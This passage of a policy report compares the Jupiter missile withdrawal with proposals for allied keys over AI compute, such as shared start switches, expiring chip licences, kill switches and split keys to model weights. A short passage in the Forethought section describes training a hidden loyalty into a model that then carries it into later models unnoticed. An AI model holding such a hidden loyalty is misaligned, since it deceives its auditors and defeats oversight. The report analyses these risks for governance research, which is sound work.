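| | Who decided | What the allies knew | Who held the indispensable part | What replaced the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters, 1962–63 | Kennedy, in a secret promise to Moscow | The hosts learned of the plan about seven weeks later, without the real reason | United States | American submarines |
| Pershing Ia, 1987–91 | Kohl, pressed by Moscow and probably Washington | Germany knew the demand; other allies were not consulted | United States | No new missile; Germany kept aircraft for American bombs |
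| Ground-launched weapons, 1991 | Bush | Selected leaders had hours of notice | United States | Nothing directly; some aircraft bombs stayed |
| Half the aircraft bombs, 1991 | NATO ministers, with the United States | Allies took part | United States | Nothing; the other half stayed |
| Bombs in Europe, 2026 | No known decision to withdraw | Open debate | United States | French and conventional forces under discussion |

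As with the Jupiters, the United States held the warheads in every case, and none of these withdrawals gave an ally a new weapon that it could stop the Americans from using. The Jupiter case was unusual for its deception. In 1987 newspapers reported the Soviet demand, and in 1991 Gorbachev heard of Bush's plan on the same day as the allies.

Kohl had the most room to choose, partly because West Germany owned the missiles and partly because he knew that Reagan badly wanted the treaty and that the Soviets said they would not sign it if it left out the Pershings. Refusing to give them up would have hurt him, but it could have delayed or wrecked the superpowers' treaty. Turkey had some of the same leverage in early 1963 but did not know it.

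Germany did even better in 1989, when it resisted missiles that had not yet arrived. NATO could hardly station them there against the government's wishes, so delay helped Germany. A host that wants to keep existing weapons lacks this advantage, because their owner can remove them.

These cases are weak evidence of what would happen if an ally were determined to keep its weapons. The Jupiters and Pershings were obsolete or nearly so, and by 1991 most Europeans welcomed the removal of the artillery. It would be a harder test if the United States decided to remove the remaining bombs now, because governments near Russia want more nuclear sharing and have no replacement ready.

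## Proposals for allied keys over AI compute, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 a few researchers have proposed giving several governments keys over the most advanced AI compute, much like the vetoes Italy and Turkey held over the use of the Jupiters. The proposals come from think tanks and academic papers, and their authors mostly present them as speculative.

### Why an ally should hold a key

The main reason for proposing allied keys is the fear that one government, or a few people inside it, could use advanced AI to take power and keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. Replacing those people with AI would remove this check. Leaders could deploy systems that obey only them. They could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which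 would then build it into later models without auditors noticing. Or they could keep for themselves the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

Most of Forethought's remedies are domestic, such as audits, legislative oversight and rules on what military AI may do, but it also recommends spreading decisions across countries. One of its models is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Forethought would rather no country put all its advanced AI development into a single project. If one did, Forethought wants courts, legislators and, "ideally", allied nations to oversee the project. Allies have an advantage over domestic overseers because a president who wants to escape supervision cannot dismiss a foreign government.

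The allies also have their own reasons to want a key. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that a mid-sized country that relies on American or Chinese AI risks data theft, bad terms of trade and losing the best models if the supplier withholds them, while one that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. A key would give such a country some bargaining power. The *Blueprint* instead recommends that these countries pool their resources and develop AI together, because they would then own the systems they depend on, which a veto over American machines would not give them.

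### A shared start switch

The idea of a shared switch goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper argues that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy freely, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Among a dozen possible policies, it describes a "start switch" that several parties would have to activate together before the riskiest computing jobs could run.

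The switch would use digital signatures. Each party would keep a secret number, called a private key, and use it to sign proposed jobs. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can forge one without the private key. The chips would begin a large job only after every party had signed it, so any party could block the job by withholding its signature.

Sastry and colleagues mainly discuss domestic signatories, such as regulators and independent auditors, but also mention an international body. The cryptography works with any signatories, so allied governments could use the same switch. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, the lock that Kennedy ordered for NATO's nuclear weapons. The techniques are comparable, but the United States used the lock to keep its own control over the weapons, while an allied key would restrain the country that has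 the machines.

A shared switch would stop any one party from starting a dangerous training run alone, but the paper warns that it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" that can refuse. The paper also notes that well-meant veto rights have blocked useful projects in other fields, sometimes including ones that served the vetoes' own purpose. An ally could, for instance, hold up a harmless training run to win a trade concession. Adding signatories makes abuse by the leading state harder, but it also gives more governments this leverage.

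The signatories would also need to know what they were signing, but a training run's details can be a company's most valuable secrets, and each government that receives them could leak them. Sastry and colleagues hope that developers could eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, lists further gaps in the design. Nobody has worked out who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys, how much delay the approvals would add, or what the chips should do if a signatory fails to answer.

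A start switch is also better suited to controlling a model's training than its later use. Sastry and colleagues would apply it to risky uses of finished models as well. That is probably harder, because an operator can divide the work of running a model among many smaller groups of chips.

### Licences that run out

Later proposals would give governments continuing control over the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. The paper is the first part of a three-part study that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned.

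In a flexHEG device, the AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can check the chip's work, report on it to outsiders without disclosing the details, and block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys. It can also blow many microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

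The processor can also require an operating licence, a signed digital permission with an expiry date. When the licence expires, the chip stops working or performs only a limited set of safe tasks. Petrie and colleagues call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a shutdown command, but blocking a renewal would only let the licence expire.

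The governments could agree that a licence needs the signature of any one of them, a majority or all. This choice decides whether an ally has a key at all:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Could one ally stop American chips? | Could the United States keep them running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | No | Yes |
| A majority | No, but several together could | No |
| All governments | Yes | No |

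The third part of the study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), applies these licences to relations between states. It mostly concerns rival powers, but the mechanism would be the same among allies. In the simplest version, each group of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to renew licences. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to do this often, but they think the threat would help states that are falling behind to negotiate, because the leader would have a reason to slow down or share its technology.

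Another option is a narrower veto that covers only large new deployments of existing models and training runs that go beyond those models. This would do less economic damage than shutting down whole data centres, but it is harder to build because the device has to recognise which jobs the veto covers.

### When a signature is missing

Aarne and Petrie would also let states put common rules into the chips, such as a ban on very large training runs that have not passed certain safety tests. In their basic design, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would each have a public key in every device. The device would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them, so the United States could not change the rules alone, even for chips on its own soil. Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners would have to install the latest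 one.

If one approver refuses to sign the next set of rules, the old rules remain in force until they expire, and then every device locks, including those of the state that refused. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use the threat of a shutdown to extract excessive concessions. In the worst case, a state that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could withhold its signature and shut down everyone else's compute while its own keeps running.

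The proposed remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the old rules, but each version has a weakness. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension takes a majority and there are only three approvers, any two could combine to make demands of the third. A majority rule would also weaken an ally's key considerably, because the ally could still block a change in the rules but could no longer stop the machines.

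A fallback could make refusals less drastic by letting devices without current rules run small jobs, or models that the authorities had approved earlier. Early versions of the hardware would probably not support this, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the fallback rules once the chips were in use.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss accepting the veto in full, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all the major parties. This would give an ally the strongest key, but it would also let each approver stop an entire industry, the danger Sastry and colleagues had warned about.

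Smaller allies might not get a signature of their own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could act as one approver. Another option is to let, say, two-thirds of the members change the rules by vote. But a coalition could then write rules that slowed down one country's chips or models, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any change.

### How a state could leave

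The mechanism restricts only the chips that contain it. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing new ones without the guarantee processor. They think this would be slow enough for the other states to react. They point out that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that the participants could keep it that way.

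The United States would find a quick exit difficult because it depends on foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and only three companies make the fast memory. The Netherlands and South Korea could therefore slow an American departure by withholding supplies, whether or not they held a key.

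Older chips are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and flexHEG devices do not yet exist. Unless states registered or retired the older chips, a government could leave the arrangement and use the ones it already had. Aarne and Petrie recognise that someone would have to manage these chips.

They also use a simple model to work out when a state would want to break an agreement. In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both a catastrophe and losing an AI race are worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and the agreement is stable while this is below 1.

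If a state values winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement (*W* = 1.5) and *d* is 10 per cent, it should defect only if its chance of winning, *p*, is above about 74 per cent. If it values winning twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie consider the first pair of values reasonable and conclude that agreements could hold. Their model has two roughly equal sides, but the United States is far ahead of most of its allies in AI. It might put its chance of beating them well above 74 per cent, and would then gain by defecting at those values. An allied key would have to reduce that chance, for example by keeping American data centres shut long enough for its allies to catch up or intervene.

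Aarne and Petrie also suspect that rules enforced by hardware would be less stable than an agreement whose members only verify each other's conduct. If a state breaks a verification agreement, the others can stop complying the same day, but if it breaks the locks on its own chips, the others may need time to remove theirs and could be worse off than if they had never had them.

### Forethought's nine founders

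The most detailed plan for allied keys is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026). Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and stop its members from training the most advanced models elsewhere. The plan defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It borrows from Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites.

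The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain. The plan leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and put half its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries.

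The plan contains two kinds of key. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and distribute parts of them to the founders. Decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The plan explicitly describes both keys as guards against "defection by the US", such as the United States seizing full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

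#### Who could unlock the weights

Unlocking the weights requires two-thirds of the nine founding countries, or six, so any four can block it. The United States would need five allies to unlock the weights and three to keep them locked.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. The project would probably split the short key that decrypts the weights rather than the weights themselves, which are enormous. Shamir's method encodes the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. For a threshold of six, the curve has a fifth-degree equation, and each founder receives a different point on it. Any six of these points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five are consistent with every possible key.

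The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only until the founders unlock them. Once six founders have combined their points, anyone who sees the result can keep a copy. A model also has to be in usable form on the chips that run it, and half of those chips would be in the United States. To stop the American government from copying a working model, the project would also need secure hardware, such as devices that never release the weights unencrypted.

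#### The votes

Votes on policy are counted differently, based on each member's investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent in total. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that keep to its rules and sells the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members, including companies. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

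Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, which is just enough. Everyone except the United States has at most 48 per cent combined, so they cannot pass anything without it.

| Founders acting together | Can they unlock the weights? | Can they keep them locked? | Can they win a vote on a major decision? |
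|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | No | No | No, with 52% of the votes |
| Any four allies | No | Yes | No |
| Any six allies, without the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| The United States and five allies | Yes | Yes | Probably only with votes from later members |
| All nine | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 67% |

Six allies could therefore decrypt a model over American objections, even though they had no right to release it. If the American government noticed this, it might worry about its allies defecting as much as they worried about the United States defecting.

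The draft treaty in the plan's appendix is weaker than the proposal itself. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement that six founders agree. It also gives companies no votes, without specifying whether their shares still count in the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only countries' shares, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 to about 67.5 per cent, enough to make every major decision alone. The plan elsewhere fixes the American share at 52 per cent, so this is probably an oversight, but allied negotiators would have to correct it. Even if the United States could decide alone, the allies would still hold their parts of the encrypted weights.

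#### The kill switches

The plan gives less detail on the kill switches than on the votes. It does not specify whether one founder could shut down a data centre alone or would need others to agree. If one were enough, New Zealand could stop the whole project. The plan also does not specify the hardware. If a switch depended on sending a stop signal to an American data centre, whoever had seized the building could block the signal by cutting the building off from the outside, a weakness that Petrie and colleagues describe. An expiring licence would avoid this.

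A footnote in the newsletter acknowledges, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this," and describes a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Because an ally could not destroy the American share, this version would be easier for Washington to accept but would protect the allies less. If the United States defected, an ally could deny it only the ally's own part of the project's compute.

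Forethought thinks the United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, keep American AI out of their markets or start their own project. Forethought advises them to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, since together they could bargain harder and check American power more effectively. It admits that many of these threats are far from current politics, but argues that governments might behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all influence.

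The author calls the plan work in progress, says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and does not intend to pursue the research. Since first writing it, the author has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because they increasingly believe that commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers want.

### What exists in hardware

Most of these keys do not exist yet. In April 2026 Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and rated each on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Shared control over training runs got the lowest rating, with the comment "No prototype exists". Ansari rated off-switches inside chips and hardware-enforced licences one step higher, as technically plausible but in need of research and development.

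Engineers could build on existing hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, leaves the factory with secret keys, checks that its software is genuine and can prove its identity to an outsider. But Nvidia designed these features to keep cloud customers' data private, and they do not protect the chip against an owner who is willing to take it apart.

Petrie has also designed a switch made of thousands of small blocks, each of which stops an essential part of the chip if its licence lapses. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to protect against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

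An allied key would face the most capable kind of attacker, a national government that possesses the machines. Ansari thinks even such a government would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, international inspection of factories and random testing to catch altered devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Allies that distrusted American designers could build the enclosures for American chips themselves.

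Ansari's review recommends governance hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals international inspectors rely on at nuclear sites. Ansari does not think the hardware needs to be impossible to break. Such hardware would help if states needed evidence of a violation before imposing sanctions, but it would help an ally less in Forethought's example, where the United States seizes the data centres and may need only a short time to gain a decisive lead.

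Protecting model weights may be feasible sooner. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also concludes that most hardware does not support full control through the chip, but considers it possible to protect weights on current machines. Ansari is more cautious about the largest models, because the secure modes of the AI chips in the review did not yet work across many chips at once. In the near term, it is therefore more realistic to encrypt a model in storage than to keep it secret while thousands of chips train or run it.

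The keys would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely. If the companies had started in April 2026, the keys would not cover most of the relevant compute until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, and developers may be able to train strong models with fewer chips or across scattered sites, which would make control through hardware less effective.

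Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about data centres inspectors already know. They argue that if everything else fails, the operator of a monitored site can cut the power. This is a simple kill switch, but whoever controls the building also controls it. They expect control to fail first over hidden compute, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

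### Whether any government has adopted one

Ansari found proposals to require several governments to approve the use of AI chips, but no detailed design that anyone had implemented. A government may have announced something since April 2026, but a working system by the end of the year is very unlikely given how long one would take to develop.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed international agreements on AI. Four include kill switches, three include licences that expire unless renewed, and four require an authority to approve training in advance. The agreements are mostly meant to prevent catastrophic risks from AI, and they do not necessarily give individual allies a key.

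Many governments would also object to a remote off-switch, especially those that import their chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because it would give whoever held the switch power over other countries' infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of AI treaties often cite as a model, cannot remotely shut down a member's reactor. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown might ease the objection, but the country with the most compute would still have the most to lose.

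The United States currently has more power to cut off its allies' access to AI than they have to shut down American AI compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* describes a June 2026 American export-control directive that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. An article in Lawfare uses "kill switch" for the power to cut off access or updates that a foreign user depends on. Contracts and product design can limit a customer's exposure, but according to the article, no guarantee can put an American-owned AI system beyond the American government's reach.

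## How the Jupiter case applies to allied keys over AI compute

Two web searches found no published work comparing the Jupiters with allied keys over AI compute, so the comparison is this report's own. The closest scholarship is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, such as the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, the arms-control treaties and the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It does not mention the Jupiters or NATO's nuclear sharing.

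Hatz argues that a historical case can supply useful concepts for AI policy, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious ones easier to discuss. Hatz accepts the differences that critics often cite when they reject such analogies: AI is a general-purpose technology, consists mostly of software and is largely in the hands of private companies. The Jupiters are most useful as a warning, because an ally's veto on their use became worthless without anyone overriding it. Designers of AI keys can check whether the same could happen to theirs, though a single case can't show how likely that is. Hatz also passes on a warning about biases in the historical record, which applies here. According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon study drew the wrong conclusions about the missile crisis because its writers did not know about the exchange.

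### The steps of 1962 and 1963 applied to AI

Kennedy and a few advisers decided in secret to give up the Turkish missiles. The United States then took back the warheads, which only it could supply, assigned the Jupiters' targets to submarines that needed no allied consent, and compensated the hosts. All four kinds of key proposed for AI could fail in a similar way, because each covers particular machines or models that the United States could replace.

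| Allied key | What an ally could stop | How the United States could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start switch | A large training run on chips that require several signatures | Train on chips without the switch |
| Operating licence | Continued use of licensed chips | Build up unlicensed chips, then let the licences lapse |
| Kill switch | A particular data centre | Block the stop signal, or build another data centre |
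| Split key to model weights | Decryption of a stored model | Copy the weights while the model is running, or train a newer model |

The United States kept secret its reason for withdrawing the Jupiters, but not the withdrawal itself. Only nine Americans knew of the promise to Khrushchev, while newspapers had reported the withdrawal by January 1963. The official explanation, that Polaris was the better weapon, was true. An American government could likewise build data centres without allied keys openly and explain that the new machines were better, which would usually be true. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Hiding a large data centre would be harder than hiding the promise was, because the project involves chip designers, manufacturers, power companies and many engineers.

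How the United States could withdraw its part of the system depends on what that part is. With the Jupiters it was the warhead, while with AI it could be the chips, the hardware that checks signatures, the software updates or the model weights.

American companies design most AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia chips alone. Washington could stop selling chips to an ally, but those already installed there would keep running. American soldiers guarded the Jupiter warheads and could fly them home, but recovering chips from a foreign data centre would need the host's cooperation, or at least its inaction.

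The maker of the signature-checking hardware decides whose signatures it accepts. If American companies made all of it, the US government could have them leave an ally's public key out of the next generation of hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to prevent this. Two blocs that distrust each other each build a processor for the device, which locks if the processors disagree, so neither bloc can make an acceptable device alone. Of these proposals, this comes closest to giving an ally its own warhead. The United States could still, however, make chips that don't need such a device.

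Cutting off software updates would work more slowly. An ally's machines would stop receiving security fixes from the supplier and, if they needed licences, would eventually lose permission to run. The United States can already cut off access to models that run on American machines, as it did with its export-control directive in June 2026.

Weights differ most from warheads because they can be copied, and a government with a working copy of a model has no need to take anything back. Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device. Even if nobody breaks the encryption, a locked model quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a new model would use 25 times as much training compute as one the allies had locked away two years earlier.

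Compensating the allies would probably be easy. Italy and Turkey accepted modest offers for missiles that were going to be removed anyway, and an ally whose key covered ageing machines would have similarly little bargaining power. Washington could offer it newer models, a guaranteed supply of chips or a seat on a committee that discusses safety rules. On that committee the ally could argue but not refuse, like the hosts when Polaris targets were chosen. Forethought already proposes giving countries outside its international project cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a share of the equity if they agree not to train frontier models themselves.

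### How quickly a key could lose its value

Suppose that every AI chip in the world carries an allied key today, that no chip made from now on does, and that total compute grows *g*-fold each year. If none of the older chips retire, the keyed share of compute after *t* years is

1 / *g*^*t*

The best current estimate of *g* is about 3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026. At that rate the keyed share would fall to a third after one year and 11 per cent after two.

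Other estimates change the result only a little. According to a headline of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, though this may refer to either the whole stock or new sales. The compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continued, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

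| Yearly growth (*g*) | Keyed share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until half the compute has no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 9 months |
| 2.6 | 38% | 15% | 6% | 9 months |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% | 8 months |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% | 7 months |

The scenario starts with allied keys on 100 per cent of compute, which is far too generous to the allies because no chip carries one today. It also assumes that all the world's chipmakers stop fitting keys at once, which is extreme in the other direction. Growth could also slow. Epoch AI notes that yearly growth in new capacity was about sixfold in 2023, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even if compute only doubled each year, the keyed share would fall to a quarter after two years.

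Escape is also easier than the world total suggests, because a government could train a frontier model without most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. If that total tripled in a year, 40 million would be new, and about 4 per cent of those would match everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

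A key over a single site would become outdated at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest site in two years will be about eleven times the size of today's.

### Differences from the Jupiters

The Jupiters were obsolete, and Kennedy gave up little by removing them. AI keys would cover some of the most valuable machines in the world, which no government would scrap just to escape an ally's veto. A government would have to build replacements first, so the allies would have some time to react. But based on the calculation, the keyed machines would probably be a small part of the total within two or three years, and the United States would then lose much less by giving them up.

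Kennedy removed the Turkish missiles partly because the Soviet Union demanded it. China would have less reason to demand the end of allied keys, since the keys would restrain American AI. They are more likely to end because of pressure inside the United States, from companies tired of waiting for foreign signatures, officials afraid of falling behind or a leader who wants no outside check. The allies could still lose their keys in a deal between the superpowers, if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI development and gave each other the signing power that allied governments had held.

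Italy and Turkey wanted the missiles to stay, mainly as proof of their standing and of the American commitment, and many Turks minded their removal. An ally that held a key because it feared dangerous AI might instead be glad to see a data centre close, and would lose only if the work continued elsewhere.

The hosts' veto placed almost no burden on the United States in peacetime, because nobody launched a Jupiter. An AI key would be a constant burden on American companies and officials, who would need allied consent for every large training run under a start switch, or at every renewal under a licence. They would therefore have more reason to get rid of it than Kennedy had to get rid of the dual key.

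The allies might also disagree about how strong the keys should be. Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, describes the same problem with the American bombs in Europe. An effective veto would make the bombs less credible as a deterrent, so the United States and the allies who feel most threatened by Russia would probably oppose it. Governments that relied on American AI for their defence might similarly prefer a programme that no other ally could stop.

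Much of Turkey's leverage came from having the missile sites on its own soil. The allies would have no such leverage over clusters in the United States, and American companies are paying for most of the world's new clusters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) projects that the largest of these companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about two-thirds of worldwide spending on data centres. Even hosting gives an ally only limited leverage, though. Majnemer notes that if a host refused to let its aircraft carry the American bombs, the United States could fly the bombs out. To prevent that, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces on the ground, and it is unclear whether any host would.

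The allies' most important advantage over Italy and Turkey is that they make things the United States needs. Neither country supplied any essential part of Polaris. Today's suppliers could slow the building of the substitute by withholding ASML's lithography machines or the advanced packaging that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, only TSMC can do at scale. South Korea's position is weaker, because one of the three makers of fast memory, Micron, is American. Forethought's plan does not include Taiwan, perhaps the strongest supplier, among the founding members who would hold keys.

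### What could make the keys last

#### Keys that allies must renew

Turkey could delay the removal of the Jupiters but could not benefit from delay for long. If a data centre's machines needed an operating licence that expired unless an ally renewed it, the ally could stop them by doing nothing. This would be a good defence against a government that suddenly seized licensed data centres and tried to keep using them.

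It would be a poor defence against a government that had prepared. If licences lasted three months and compute tripled each year, the world's stock of compute would grow by about 32 per cent between renewals. A government could keep renewing the licences for the old machines while all the new ones ran without licences. If the allies refused to sign after two years, they would shut down only about a ninth of the total.

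Such a licence creates dependence, because a diplomatic quarrel, a lost signing key or a failed connection could stop ordinary commercial services as well as dangerous projects. The United States would probably ask for an emergency exception, for which there is a nuclear precedent. Majnemer describes a 1963 agreement that required both Canada and the United States to authorise the use of American warheads in Canada. Two years later the governments specified emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on North America or a NATO ally, in which the commander of their joint air defences could act without Canadian authorisation. A similar exception for AI would probably apply in the crises in which an ally was most likely to want to refuse.

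#### Compute on allied soil

Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's compute outside the United States. A host country could then guard the buildings, cut the power or refuse to let the chips leave. It would be in a stronger position than Turkey was, because a data centre can run other models without the American model weights, whereas a Jupiter had no military use without its warhead.

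The half in the United States would still be a complete working system, so the American government could take it over and carry on alone unless that half also needed allied signatures. New machines would have to be divided too. If half of today's compute were abroad but all the growth took place in the United States, the foreign share would fall to about 6 per cent in two years if total compute tripled each year.

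Building abroad would also be expensive. Forethought acknowledges that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that supply is easier to expand there. Every additional site would give spies another place to steal weights. Some sites would be closer to a war. Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the conflict that began in February 2026. Washington might also worry that a host would seize the machines, much as it once worried that Turkey would fire the missiles without permission.

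#### Keys on every new chip

Growth in compute would help the allies if every new chip carried a key. If compute tripled each year, chips with keys would make up 67 per cent of total compute after one year and 89 per cent after two. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to track all new AI chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, because so few companies can make them. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are likely to be the main obstacles with the United States.

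The keys would have to cover nearly all AI compute. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 180 million H100 equivalents in two years, manufacturers would have added 160 million. If 1 per cent of that addition had no key, the uncovered compute would be 1.6 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than the largest known data centre contains today.

Older chips without keys would also remain. Companies would need at least eighteen months to develop the devices, and at the current growth rate the stock of chips without keys would by then be about five times its present size. Keys would also do little about a model that someone had already copied, or about future methods that let developers train dangerous models on consumer hardware.

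Aarne and Petrie's safeguards would be intrusive. Inspectors from each bloc would work in the factories, cameras would run continuously, and separate organisations would test the security processors. The two-processor design might raise the cost of protection from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, an extra $5 billion for every $100 billion of chips. That seems affordable, but it would probably be harder to persuade American companies to let foreign officials watch them make their most valuable products.

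#### Finding clusters without keys

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and is hard to hide, so allies would usually notice one before it was finished. But a government might not need to build anything to get more compute. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was running advertising systems, smaller companies' models and other commercial work, and a government with emergency powers could take some of it over.

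Smaller secret sites are a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a state might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. The danger depends heavily on the cluster's size. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run used 40 per cent of that capacity, 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10^27 operations, the limit above which Forethought's treaty would require permission. A cluster of 10,000 would need about eight years.

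Detection would also require allies to inspect or spy on a friendly country, and it would help only if they could act on what they found. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would deter a violation. Italy and Turkey knew about the Polaris submarines, one of which even visited Izmir, but they could not stop the Americans from relying on Polaris.

The supplier countries might be able to respond if they agreed in advance to stop deliveries of chips, memory and lithography machines. They would have to act quickly. If they took six months to notice the change and agree on an embargo, 42 per cent of the world's compute would already have no key, assuming threefold annual growth and no keys on any new chip. An embargo would not switch off those machines, and the suppliers would lose their best customers.

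#### A rule against substitutes

Forethought's draft treaty includes a rule meant to prevent substitution. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model could not automate much of AI research.

The voting rules undermine this protection. Approving an outside training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have with 52 per cent of the votes. The same majority could raise the limit. Enforcement is on the list and would need two-thirds of the votes. Because the draft does not take away an accused member's vote, the United States could block any action against itself.

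The treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements by 2045, or within five years of developing AGI if that came sooner. The allies might therefore have to renegotiate their keys just after the United States had gained the most from the project, when it least needed its allies.

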